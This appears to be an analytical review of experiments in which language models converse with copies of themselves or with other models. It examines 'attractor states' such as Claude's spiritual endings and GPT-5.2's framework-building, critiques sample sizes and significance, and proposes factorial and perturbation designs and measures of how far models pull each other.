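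*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the MATS post, seems to include only one run of each opening prompt. For one version of OLMo, two of the five conversations ended in meditative phrases, and the other three each ended differently. If each prompt was run only once, readers can't tell whether OLMo is sensitive to small changes in wording or whether five runs of a single prompt would have varied just as much.

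The same reasoning works for numerical measures, such as the share of turns that contain farewells. Suppose each prompt is run four times, the variance between runs of the same prompt is 0.04 on average, and the prompts' averages have a variance of 0.03. Chance alone would give averages of four runs a variance of 0.04/4 = 0.01, so differences between prompts account for the remaining 0.02. A single run of a randomly chosen prompt has a variance of 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, a third of which comes from the prompt.

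Repeat runs do have a cost. With these variances and a budget of 20 conversations, the standard error of the overall average is

√(0.02 / prompts + 0.04 / conversations)

That gives 0.055 for 20 prompts run once each, 0.063 for ten prompts run twice, 0.077 for five prompts run four times, and 0.148 for one prompt run 20 times. Someone who only wants the average should therefore use as many prompts as possible. But running ten prompts twice is nearly as precise and also shows how much of the variation is chance.

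### What small samples allow

If all five of a model's conversations end the same way, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate of that ending runs from about 48% to 100%. The lower limit is about 48% because, at that rate, all five conversations would end that way only 2.5% of the time (0.478⁵ ≈ 0.025).

Comparing two models is even harder. If one reaches an ending in five of five conversations and another in two of five, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the second model reached that ending in at most one of five conversations (p = 0.048 for one of five).

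Larger samples narrow the range a lot. If 100 of the 200 Claude Mythos Preview conversations in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* were mainly about uncertainty, the exact interval would be about 43% to 57%.

This calculation treats the conversations as independent, although they came from several wordings of the opening prompt. Suppose there were ten wordings with 20 conversations each, and a fifth of the variance came from the wording. For predicting what other wordings would do, the 200 conversations would be worth only

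200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42

independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 34% to 66%.

### A different topic and a list of prohibitions

The MATS author changed the topic and the instructions for GPT-5.2, first separately and then together. The results form a small table:

| | Free choice of topic | Asked to discuss climbing |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | A governance framework, refined over and over | A loop about how gyms grade climbs |
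| The same, plus a ban on designing systems | A procedure for choosing a ten-minute task | Climbing to the end, in the style of a diagnosis |

In the climbing conversation, the two instances discussed why grades differ between gyms, then polished a one-line explanation for strangers until both kept repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale". A topic classifier could label this "climbing", while a repetition measure would find a perfect loop. Whether the conversation reached GPT-5.2's usual attractor depends on whether that attractor is defined as a theme (building systems) or a behaviour (refining a small product until nothing is left to change).

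The prohibition test used the opening "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want." The system prompt asked the model to talk like a person and avoid nine things, including frameworks, code and decision trees. The conversation began by discussing people who are busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, one instance was asking the other to pick one word for a problem and one for a type of work, so it could reply with a single ten-minute task. The last message gave rules for writing a rough paragraph, including a list of banned hedging words.

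The prohibitions themselves may have contributed to this failure to follow instructions, because they put frameworks and decision trees into the model's context before the first message. A control with nine unrelated prohibitions, such as rules against discussing food, would show how much the list contributed.

With both changes, the models kept discussing climbing, but they analysed it as a chain of failures in which the body swings, then the feet slip, then the handhold seems to give way. The author sees in this the same precision that GPT-5.2 brings to designing protocols. But human climbers also discuss technique this way, so showing that the style is specific to GPT-5.2 would require giving another model the same prompts.

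The author ran the combined test three times, with roughly similar results. Three out of three gives a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for how often that result occurs. The post shows only one conversation for each separate change.

A reader, wyatt_walls, raised doubts about the system prompt used for Claude Opus 4.5, so these runs may differ from the Opus runs in their instructions as well as their model.

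### Neutral roles and three repeat runs

Ko and Geiping ran tests with neutral discussants and with three repeat runs, and they show the results mainly in two plots on the two-dimensional plane. Repeat runs that look close together in these plots could be far apart in the full space.

The repeat runs could be used to test Ko and Geiping's claim that a model's endpoint region doesn't depend on the topic. If that were strictly true, two debates on different topics would end about as far apart as two runs on the same topic, even without topic-centring. If debates on the same topic ended much closer together, the topic would still matter. Publishing these two average distances for each model would let readers check.

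### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversations

Kong and colleagues tested many more changes against their standard simulation, usually over 200 rounds and with three runs per model. For scale, under standard settings GPT-4-mini's distance from the start averages about 0.12 and its distance between runs about 0.28.

The table shows the estimated change in both distances. A range covers all the models and settings tried.

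| Change | Models | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0, 0.5, 1.2 or 2, not 0.9 | 4 | −0.15 to 0.06 | −0.34 to 0.09 |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens, not 200 | 4 | −0.05 to 0.06 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
| Word choice that avoids recent content | 1 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| No long-term memory | 1 | Lower | −0.18 |
| A wider selection of memories | 4 | −0.07 to 0.03 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
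| Six other prompts, including personas | 4 | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.22 to 0.03 |
| Three model families in one conversation | 3 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| "Uncensored" models | 2 | −0.04 and 0.01 | −0.11 and 0.10 |
| Steering against sycophancy | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Training for diversity | 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 1, 5 or 10 participants, not 3 | 4 | −0.08 to 0.08 | −0.28 to 0.22 |
| Two other harnesses | 5 | −0.13 to 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.05 |
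| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | 1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the number of different words by about 36 for Phi-4 and 21 for GPT-4-mini. Yet Phi-4's distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and its distance between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini's distances also fell sharply. The transcripts at temperature 2 contain fragments of code and half-words from several languages. Averaging dozens of such messages probably gives every block nearly the same embedding, which may be the only reason the distances are low.

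Kong and colleagues describe a rough inverted U, with conversations travelling farthest at intermediate temperatures. They don't conclude that higher temperatures generally reduce variety of meaning. GPT-4-mini fits the inverted U, but DeepSeek-V3 travelled farther at both 0.5 and 1.2 than at 0.9. With three runs per setting, that dip could easily be chance.

Some of the other changes altered more than their names suggest. The method that avoids recent content always picks the highest-scoring token, while the standard runs sample at random, so less randomness may explain why its runs ended up more alike. One set of personas used biographies of three scholars, which introduced the experiment's own subject. Herbert Simon's mentions "attractor-like solutions", and Judea Pearl's has him asking what drives convergence. Every run used the same biographies, so they were poorly suited to making the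 runs differ.

Removing long-term memory from GPT-4-mini also made separate runs more alike. The memory may preserve differences that appear in a run's early rounds. This would fit the results at temperature 0, where different random names were enough to make the runs differ.

To test whether sycophancy causes convergence, Kong and colleagues changed Llama 3 8B's internal activations as it wrote. This cut its preference for agreeing answers by 58% on a separate benchmark. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the altered model began its answer with "No". The conversations didn't become noticeably more varied. This is some evidence that sycophancy isn't the main cause, but only for one small model. When a single model continued its own text, with no partner to agree with, the text also moved away from its starting point and then slowed down.

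### Why the one clear gain didn't count

Training for diversity was the only intervention that significantly increased the distance between runs (by 0.26, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0003). Kong and colleagues trained Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning during the conversations. At each step, the model produced six candidate messages, and the training rewarded those least similar to the previous two rounds and the first three. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original version, but the reward didn't directly measure whether the text made sense.

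The model soon wrote nonsense. In one run it repeated "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code, and in another it kept returning to the word "mathematical". Each run repeated something different, so the runs were far apart. The number of different words levelled off early, but kept growing in the untrained model's runs.

The distance from the start also rose significantly, by 0.40. But when Kong and colleagues measured from the second block instead of the first, the increase was 0.09 and not significant. The conversations made one large jump early on, and there is no clear evidence that they kept moving further away afterwards.

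At temperature 2, incoherent text made runs look almost identical, and after the training it made them look very different. Distances therefore need a separate coherence check. Kong and colleagues inspected the transcripts and published an excerpt from each run, which is convincing for text this broken. For milder cases, it would be better to have people or a judge rate coherence without knowing the condition, and to exclude incoherent runs under a rule set in advance.

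### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

For GPT-4-mini, the standard error of the change in distance from the start is typically about 0.04. With three runs in each group, the true increase would have to be roughly 0.14 for the test to detect it four times out of five. The standard distance is 0.12, so an intervention would have to more than double it to have a good chance of being detected. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the required increase even larger.

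For Phi-4 in the AutoGen harness, the estimated increase was 0.20, with a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.42. The increase was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with a very large change as well as with none.

Looking at each model separately can also hide a small, consistent effect. One prompt told the models to treat their memories as a blacklist and choose a new direction every time. The distance from the start rose for all four models, by 0.02, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.06, though none of the increases was significant alone. The average increase was 0.054, with a standard error of about 0.019, which would be significant if this were the only comparison. But this pattern was picked out of dozens of results, and the distance between runs didn't increase. The prompt would still be a good candidate for a larger experiment.

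The evidence looks stronger for the distance between runs, where 60 of the 73 estimated changes are negative, but many of these comparisons share the same standard runs. If a model's three standard runs happened to end unusually far apart, nearly every intervention on that model would seem to reduce variety. The three distances between three runs are also not independent, because each run contributes to two of them. The analysis treats them as separate clusters, so its p-values for this measure are probably too small.

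Kong and colleagues found no intervention that produced a large, coherent and consistent gain across models, though they acknowledge that they tried only one or a few versions of each method. Ruling out moderate gains would take more runs, and their check with six runs per model shows how quickly the errors shrink.

### Returning after a push

Kong and colleagues came closest to testing whether a conversation returns to its attractor when they added unrelated passages to the prompts of three GPT-4-mini instances every 30 rounds. The distance from the start fluctuated around these additions, but the conversations didn't move away permanently. The average distance over the three runs was 0.203.

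This result doesn't establish that the conversation returned to where it was before the push, because it could be the same distance from the start but in a different place. Kong and colleagues don't report how long recovery took or how far the conversation ended up from its position just before the push. They also kept the passages out of the long-term memory, so the source of the disturbance soon disappeared. Their comparison to a spring pulling the conversation back would need evidence that larger displacements produce a stronger pull.

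A direct test would start with a settled conversation and make three copies of it at, say, turn 20. Two copies continue untouched, and the third receives a message about an unrelated subject, which stays in its history. The excess distance caused by the push is then

X(t) = average distance from the pushed copy to the untouched copies − distance between the untouched copies

Suppose the untouched copies stay 0.15 apart. If the pushed copy is 0.60 from them at turn 21 and 0.16 at turn 35, its excess distance has fallen from 0.45 to 0.01, and the conversation has returned to where the untouched copies are. If the distance levels off at 0.40, the push has moved the conversation somewhere else. *Mapping LLM attractor states* proposes that attractors resist disturbance only "up to a point", so the test should include both short and long insertions.

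### A small factorial experiment

A factorial design tests every combination of several changes, so each conversation provides information about all of them. This version is small enough for one person to run:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Opening prompt | 3 that leave the topic free and 3 on specific topics |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant", or a neutral line saying that two participants are talking |
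| Temperature | 0.6 or 1.0 |
| Repeat runs | 5 of each combination |

The 6 × 2 × 2 design gives 24 combinations and 120 conversations per model. At 30 messages each, that makes 3,600 messages per model. Running the combinations in random order prevents a change on the provider's side from affecting only one setting. Before starting, the researcher should decide on the labelling rule (for example, the main theme of the last five turns), the convergence threshold and the coherence check.

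The five runs of a single combination are too few to establish much on their own, but the comparison between system prompts uses 60 conversations on each side. If about half of the conversations reach the ending, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points. It is harder to establish whether the system prompt matters more for free topics than for specific ones, because the margin on that comparison is about 36 points. Any general claim about free topics also rests on only three prompts, and more repeat runs would not change that.

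The return test can use one conversation from each of the 24 combinations. Making three copies of each conversation at turn 20 and continuing every copy for 20 more turns adds 1,440 messages.

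## What different model families converge on

Claude Opus 4's drift into spiritual language is the best-known result of these experiments, but it isn't typical. In February 2026, instances of GPT-5.2 designed procedures and kept revising them, while instances of Grok 4.1 Fast produced increasingly wild strings of invented cosmic words. Newer Claude models also end their conversations differently from Opus 4.

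There is more evidence about Claude models than about most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares nine Claude models, with 200 conversations for each. For most other companies' models, the main source is the MATS post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, which has five conversations per model.

| Date | Model | Set-up and sample | Pattern | Evidence |
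|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Free conversation, 200 runs of 30 turns | Consciousness, then thanks, then mostly spiritual language | Strong, for one kind of opening prompt |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Free conversation, 5 runs of 30 turns | Frameworks and procedures, revised repeatedly | Limited, but a few runs with other prompts look similar |
| February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Free conversation, 5 runs of 30 turns | Escalating mystical wordplay | Limited |
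| February 2026 | OLMo 3 and 3.1 | Free conversation, 5 runs per training checkpoint | Changes during training, with no single pattern in the released models | Suggestive |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | Free conversation, about 30 runs | Repeated bullet points about technology | Weak, an informal report by a reader |
| April 2026 | Nine Claude models | Free conversation, 200 runs of 30 turns each | Topics and endings differ between generations | Strong, for one kind of opening prompt |
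| June 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Debates of 20 turns on 20 topics | Mutual praise, with similar endings on all topics | Moderate, mostly one run per topic |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 | Three instances talking for 1,000 rounds, 3 runs per model | Settles at a steady distance from the start | Strong on staying in a region, weak on which region |

The last row has the newest models, but Kong and colleagues measured distances, so it doesn't tell us what those models talked about.

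### Claude from Sonnet 4 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic had two instances of each model talk for 30 turns, starting from different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the main results. The two values marked "about" come from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, the unofficial summary, and seem to have been read off the card's bar charts. A dash means the card's text gives no value.

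| Model | Leading topic | Ending | Emoji per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – | – |
| Opus 4 | Consciousness, about 35% | – | – |
| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% | 1,306 |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Single emoji, about 65% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | – | No spiritual bliss | 0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% | – |
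| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Inability to conclude, 55% | 37 |

Most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. If the conversations are independent, the 95% interval around Sonnet 4's 72% runs from about 65% to 78%. The bliss ending, with its capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, disappears from the 4.5 generation onwards. Finding none in 200 conversations still allows for a true rate of up to 1.8%, so a larger sample might contain a few.

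The change in topic is probably smaller than the percentages suggest. Consciousness falls from 72% for Sonnet 4 to under 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview most often opens by asking its partner for an unrehearsed answer about what its experience is like, and the uncertainty it then discusses is about its own experience. A judge using a broad label such as "the inner life of AI" would group many of these conversations with Sonnet 4's. Anthropic doesn't explain in this part of the card how it assigned topics or separated similar ones.

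Emoji counts don't depend on such choices, and they confirm that the style changed. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2, or about 40 across all 200 conversations. Opus 4.5's results alone would have been a poor guide to the next version, Opus 4.6, which ended 57% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji.

The emoji also differed between models. The older models tended to use stars and infinity signs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used waving hands and thumbs-up, and Mythos Preview tended to use handshakes, ocean waves and seedlings. The description of Opus 4.5 is based on only about 40 emoji.

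Some of the endings may be different responses to being unable to end the conversation. Anthropic mentions no way for the models to leave, so a pair that has finished can only fill the remaining turns with single emoji, blank space or discussion of why it can't stop. Mythos Preview's conversations most often end with that discussion. With an exit option, many of them might end earlier, as Opus 4's did in 2025.

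One published Mythos Preview conversation shows how hard the endings can be to classify. It opens with a question about experience, and one instance soon writes that both may have been giving polished answers. They write a sonnet about a function that calls itself, then try to finish. One sends a handshake emoji and later promises to let any further symbol end the conversation. The other thanks it in words instead of sending a symbol, and the excerpt ends with a turtle emoji. A judge would label this an inability to conclude after reading the promises, but could call it a collapse into emoji after reading only the shortest messages.

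*What am I looking at?*, an undated personal project, extends the comparison back to Claude Opus 3. It tracks seven groups of concepts, including simulation, cooperation and bliss, over 40 turns of self-play. In the Opus 3 conversation, all seven are active for about ten turns, and then bliss takes over. The Opus 4 conversation shows a weaker version of this pattern. There seems to be only one conversation per model. The plots scale each concept to its own maximum, so the colours show when a concept peaked but not whether it was more common than the others.

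Mythos Preview's tendency toward its most common topic may also show up in single answers. Anthropic asked several Claude models 25 times each whether they endorse Claude's constitution, the document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. All 25 of Mythos Preview's answers included the point that a model trained on the document can't judge it independently, as did 13 of Opus 4.6's. Scott Alexander's explanation requires an initial bias like this, which long conversations would then amplify. But asking a model whether it endorses the constitution is likely to prompt this doubt, so questions unrelated to Claude would be a better test.

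Anthropic describes the differences as distinct "personalities", but adds that they could also be trained habits of style.

### Why Claude Opus 4 has two very different figures

Anthropic's 2025 system card reported that consciousness came up in 90 to 100% of Opus 4's conversations. In the later tests, consciousness was the leading topic at only about 35%. Both figures can be right because they count different things.

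The 2025 rule counts every conversation in which the models quickly began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their existence. The later rule counts only those mainly about consciousness. If a model moves on to bliss as readily as Opus 4, a stronger drift towards bliss could lower the share of its conversations that are mainly about consciousness.

The later list of topics was also more detailed. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, it had separate categories for consciousness, introspection, uncertainty, performance and the conversation itself. Anthropic's 2025 description of the first phase was broad enough to cover most of these. Suppose that all 200 conversations begin with the two instances comparing their inner lives, and that the main topic is consciousness in 70, introspection in 60, and gratitude or cosmic unity in 70. The 2025 rule would count all 200 conversations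 (100%), while the later rule would count only the 70 mainly about consciousness (35%).

The card's wording supports this reading. Anthropic writes that the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models "gravitate overwhelmingly" towards consciousness and experience, which would be an odd description of 35% of conversations unless many of the rest were about experience under another label.

The other possible causes look less important. Sampling error would put the 35% between about 28% and 42%, which doesn't close the gap, and neither would a slightly misread bar. The opening prompts differed, but both sets invited the models to do as they liked. Differences in the harness or system prompt are harder to rule out because Anthropic doesn't describe either in enough detail. Applying both rules to one set of transcripts would show how much the counting rule matters.

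The two studies also classify endings differently. In 2025, Anthropic treated spiritual language and near-silence as stages of one progression. The 2026 comparison puts exchanges of blank space in a separate category, so a conversation that passed through bliss and then fell silent might no longer count as bliss. The 32% for Opus 4.1 may therefore understate how many of its conversations went through a spiritual phase. That figure also can't replace the missing percentage for Opus 4, which is a different model.

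### GPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek

GPT-5.2 tends to turn an open invitation into a task. In one conversation in the MATS post, two instances developed a "Growth Contract", a plan for somebody's professional development. By version 3.1, they needed a job function, a field and a constraint to continue. One instance asked for them, and the other said it had no job and asked the same question back. The first then chose engineering and offered four projects, including a better procedure for recovering locked accounts.

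The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" may also contribute, because a plan with blanks to fill in gives two assistants something to do when there is no user. But not every model given this prompt wrote plans, so it can't be the whole explanation.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did something similar when a reader of the post tried the set-up. The two instances wrote long outlines about involving parents, teachers and officials in the use of AI in schools, and each message expanded on the one before. Another reader reported running about 30 conversations from slightly different open-ended prompts, most of which ended in repeated bullet points, usually about AI or some other technology.

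GPT-4o's conversations can also end very differently. The first reader described conversations between a participant with a mystical persona and GPT-4o with no persona description, in which both wrote about breath, silence and a home that "was allowed". The reader said such personas are hard to produce in a test but reliably lead to this ending once they appear. None of the 30 open-ended conversations ended this way. If these reports are representative, GPT-4o has at least two attractors, and the starting point determines which one it reaches.

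Grok 4.1 Fast's free conversations escalate into what the post's author calls "word salad". Examples include "YOTTOMNI GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS" and a line that goes from membranes and Bayesian statistics to a list of Greek letters. A theme classifier would probably label this text mystical, even though it has little meaning.

In another Grok self-play conversation, one instance played a human user and began by asking for help with spreadsheet pivot tables. Several turns later, the two instances were exchanging capitalised updates on fantasy football, video-game bosses and beer. The conversation still escalated, but without the mysticism. Escalation may be the more stable part of Grok's behaviour, but this is a guess based on one such conversation. The test would be easy to repeat with other roles.

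The same change of role had a different effect on Claude (apparently Opus 4.5, based on the file names). The instance playing the user described closing its laptop and said goodbye but kept replying, and the two instances exchanged hearts. The short excerpt in the post contains seven emoji, while Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2 per conversation in Anthropic's tests, so even a trait that looks almost fixed over 200 conversations can change with the role.

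The most detailed self-play measurements for Gemini come from debates rather than free conversation. In Ko and Geiping's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's debates ended closer together than any other model's, and the two instances praised each other heavily. The assigned topics and roles may have shaped this, so it doesn't establish what Gemini would discuss given a free choice.

The evidence on DeepSeek is harder to compare with the rest. *Mapping LLM attractor states* drew its five clusters from conversations that people had supplied, and its author doesn't think they cover all of DeepSeek-V3's possible attractor states.

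A reader calculated compression ratios from the MATS files for models from all these companies, though the ratios measure repetition and not themes. The ratios for DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, and the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models all lie between about 9 and 12. Two files for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, have ratios of 9.7 and 11.3, a difference of more than half that range. So this measure doesn't separate the leading companies' models from one another.

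Models from the same company can differ more. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a ratio of 18.0, about twice that of the two Gemini 3 models. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), has a ratio of 23, compared with 11 and 15 for two larger ones. Smaller models don't always have higher ratios, since Llama 3.3 70B has a ratio of 34 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B has 17.

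### OLMo at different stages of training

Finished models from different companies differ in size, data and training methods, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. OLMo allows a closer comparison because its developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

After learning to predict text, OLMo goes through three further stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, which uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass a check. The MATS post reports five conversations at each of several checkpoints, using a version of OLMo that answers directly and one that reasons first. For the second version, the reasoning was removed from the messages.

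Conversations were most repetitive after supervised fine-tuning. At the early step-1,000 checkpoint, the instances repeated a list of safety policies followed by a growing chain of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations became exact loops in which the instances sent the same paragraphs back and forth. In the version that answers directly, the loops began between turns 2 and 11 and consisted of phrases like "I'm here to assist".

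After preference training, the conversations were more varied and included a programming tutorial, a fantasy story with a developing plot and plans for a festival about artificial general intelligence, though some still looped. The author found the richest content early in reinforcement learning, at steps 50 and 500, when the models discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid.

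By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had become calm and minimal. One instance wrote "(Just being. Together.)" with a leaf emoji, and the other answered that it was listening and waiting. The released model sometimes did this too, but the author concludes that neither released version has one clear attractor.

The compression ratios give a partial check on this explanation. For the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons first, the reader's list has 13 files from supervised fine-tuning, with a median ratio of 30. The five files from later stages have ratios between 14.6 and 17.3, and only one of the 13 earlier files falls in that range. In an older model, OLMo 2, the ratio falls from 20.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 16.5 after preference training and 15.0 on release. Verbatim repetition therefore seems to fall after supervised fine-tuning in two generations of OLMo.

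The ratios don't show a clear trend within supervised fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages for the five checkpoints range from 25 to 35 in no particular order. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the ratio rises from 22 at step 1,000 to 46 at step 43,000, but each step has only one file. The turn towards calm can't be confirmed from the list because it has no file for step 2,300 of reinforcement learning.

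These results fit only part of the author's theory that long conversations push models back towards the behaviour of a base model. Base models are known for exact repetition, and it was worst in the checkpoints with the least further training. But the repeated text was offers of help and safety policies, which models learn from assistant training. Running the original base model in the same way would help test the theory, but the reader's list has no such run.

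### What five conversations per checkpoint can show

Five conversations per checkpoint are enough to detect a change from always looping to never looping. If all five looped before preference training and none did afterwards, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.008. If two still looped afterwards, the difference would not be significant. The MATS post doesn't give an exact count of loops for every checkpoint, so the compression ratios are helpful as supporting evidence for this change.

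The evidence for the calm phase is weaker. If none of the five conversations at an earlier checkpoint was calm, comparing them with the four out of five that were calm at step 2,300 gives p = 0.048. If one was calm, p rises to 0.21. The author also looked at many checkpoints and described the patterns after reading the transcripts, which makes it easier to find a striking difference by chance.

More conversations would fix the counting problem but wouldn't identify the cause. The training stages always come in the same order, so a change during reinforcement learning could be due to the rewards, the questions used at that stage or the additional training. Each checkpoint also carries the effects of earlier stages. And the checkpoints of one model come from a single training run, which might have gone differently with another random seed.

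A better experiment would start from one preference-trained checkpoint and continue training it under two different reward rules for the same number of steps. Fifty conversations per version would give a good chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points in the share of calm endings. Repeating the training runs would show whether the difference comes from the reward or from variation between runs. The OLMo results support a link between the training stage and the amount of verbatim repetition, but they don't show what makes a model calm.

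### Which differences appear under one protocol

The differences between Claude generations are the best supported because Anthropic gave all nine models the same number of turns and the same kind of opening prompt. The exact percentages depend on the labels, but the emoji counts and the disappearance of the bliss ending would be hard to explain by labelling alone.

Differences between companies also appear under a shared protocol, on a much smaller scale. Given the five opening prompts in the MATS post, GPT-5.2 responded with frameworks and Grok with wordplay. One reader found the prompts "vaguely hippie-ish" and suspected that they encouraged spiritual talk. Their tone can't explain the difference between the two models by itself, although a neutral prompt might change either result.

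Ko and Geiping also ran debates under a shared protocol. The average final positions differed between models, as did traits such as praise and rebuttal. The models also took different positions when they had no assigned side. On a scale from 1 to 5, Grok 4.1 settled on more supportive answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint of 3. The topics included school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty, so the averages probably reflect a general readiness to support proposals more than any political outlook.

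The popular contrast between a spiritual Claude and a practical GPT comes mostly from comparing Claude Opus 4 in a May 2025 study with GPT-5.2 in a February 2026 study. Under the MATS protocol, the published Claude Opus 4.5 conversation is about honesty and self-awareness and ends with polite goodbyes and blank messages. That still differs from GPT-5.2 designing a Growth Contract, but the contrast is much smaller.

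Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to discuss the conversation itself is the clearest case of a trait that carries over between protocols. The conversation was the main topic in half of its free conversations. In Ko and Geiping's debates, where it had an assigned topic, it still commented on the conversation far more than any other model. The two findings come from different research groups, which used different prompts and measures.

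Grok was less consistent. In free conversation, Grok 4.1 Fast abandoned ordinary meaning for mystical wordplay, while in the debates Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative model and scored highest for rationality. The two names may refer to different versions, which could explain the difference. But the debates also gave the model a topic to return to, so the wordplay may appear only when Grok has no assigned topic.

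## Pairing different models

When two different models talk, the conversation may end the way one model's conversations usually do, somewhere in between, or somewhere new. To tell which happened, a researcher needs to know how each model's conversations with a copy of itself end. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini both end debates with copies of themselves in praise. If a debate between the two also ends in mutual praise, that doesn't show that one led the other into it, because either would probably have got there without the other.

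A model in self-play is still being influenced, because its copy amplifies its habits. To apply the invented warmth rule for compounding bias, suppose model A keeps 90% of the warmth of the message it reads and adds 1 point, so its self-play settles at 10. Model B also keeps 90% but adds nothing, so its self-play settles at 0. When A and B talk, A's messages settle at about 5.3 and B's at about 4.7, so each has moved 47% of the way towards the other's self-play. A's messages are cooler than in self-play only because B doesn't add a point to each reply, as a copy of A would.

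If B keeps only 50% of the warmth it reads, A settles at 1.8 and B at 0.9. A has moved 82% of the way and B only 9%. So a model can look very influential just because it carries over little from its partner's messages.

### Four measures

Ko and Geiping compare each model's final message in a mixed debate with the self-play endpoints on the same topic. Let s(A) and s(B) be the self-play endpoints of models A and B, and let m(A) and m(B) be their endpoints when they debate each other.

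Partnerward pull is how far a model moves along the line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's, as a fraction of the line's length:

pull(A) = [(m(A) − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A))] / |s(B) − s(A)|²

A pull of 0 means no movement along the line, 1 means the model has gone all the way to its partner's self-play endpoint, and a negative pull means it has moved away. Dominance is the difference between the two pulls:

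dominance of A over B = pull(B) − pull(A)

Pair contraction shows how much closer the two models end to each other than their self-play endpoints are:

contraction = 1 − |m(A) − m(B)| / |s(A) − s(B)|

Off-axis drift is the part of a model's movement at right angles to the line, again as a fraction of the line's length:

drift(A) = |m(A) − s(A) − pull(A) × (s(B) − s(A))| / |s(B) − s(A)|

For example, suppose A ends at (0, 0) and B at (4, 0) in self-play, while in the mixed conversation A ends at (1, 2) and B at (2, 1). A has moved 1 of the 4 units towards B, so its pull is 0.25. B has moved 2 units towards A, so its pull is 0.50. A's dominance is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The mixed endpoints are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, compared with 4 in self-play, so the contraction is 1 − 1.41/4, or 65%. A's off-axis drift is 2/4 = 0.50 and B's is 1/4 = 0.25.

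If B had ended at (2, −1) instead, the pulls, dominance and drifts would be the same, but the mixed endpoints would be 3.16 apart and the contraction would be only 21%. Off-axis drift measures how far a model moved sideways but not in which direction, so contraction is needed to show whether the models moved sideways in the same direction.

### Which models moved

These are each model's averages in the June 2026 debates, which lasted 20 turns. The last column gives the off-axis drift that Ko and Geiping would expect from a model's ordinary variation between topics.

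| Model | Partners | Pull (95% interval) | Off-axis drift | Expected drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 0.665 (0.586 to 0.742) | 0.788 | 0.950 |
| Nemotron | 5 | 0.588 (0.554 to 0.623) | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5 | 0.540 (0.491 to 0.586) | 0.869 | 0.679 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 0.517 (0.484 to 0.551) | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0.442 (0.402 to 0.483) | 0.773 | 0.650 |
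| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 0.357 (0.326 to 0.388) | 0.773 | 0.667 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0.266 (0.235 to 0.298) | 0.734 | 0.748 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least. It also had positive dominance over all five of its partners, though the size varied a lot:

| Partner | Haiku's dominance (95% interval) | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.538 (0.432 to 0.639) | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.507 (0.451 to 0.570) | 32.2% |
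| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.484 (0.365 to 0.603) | 36.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.263 (0.139 to 0.399) | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.042 (−0.089 to 0.180) | 26.9% |

The interval for Qwen includes zero, so the claim that Haiku dominates "all partners" is only supported for four of them.

Nemotron moved a long way towards the endpoint of Haiku's self-play debates. Yet the two models' final messages were hardly closer to each other than their self-play endpoints were, and the interval for the reduction in distance runs from −5.5% to 16.8%. Haiku's dominance therefore doesn't mean that its partner ended up writing the same things.

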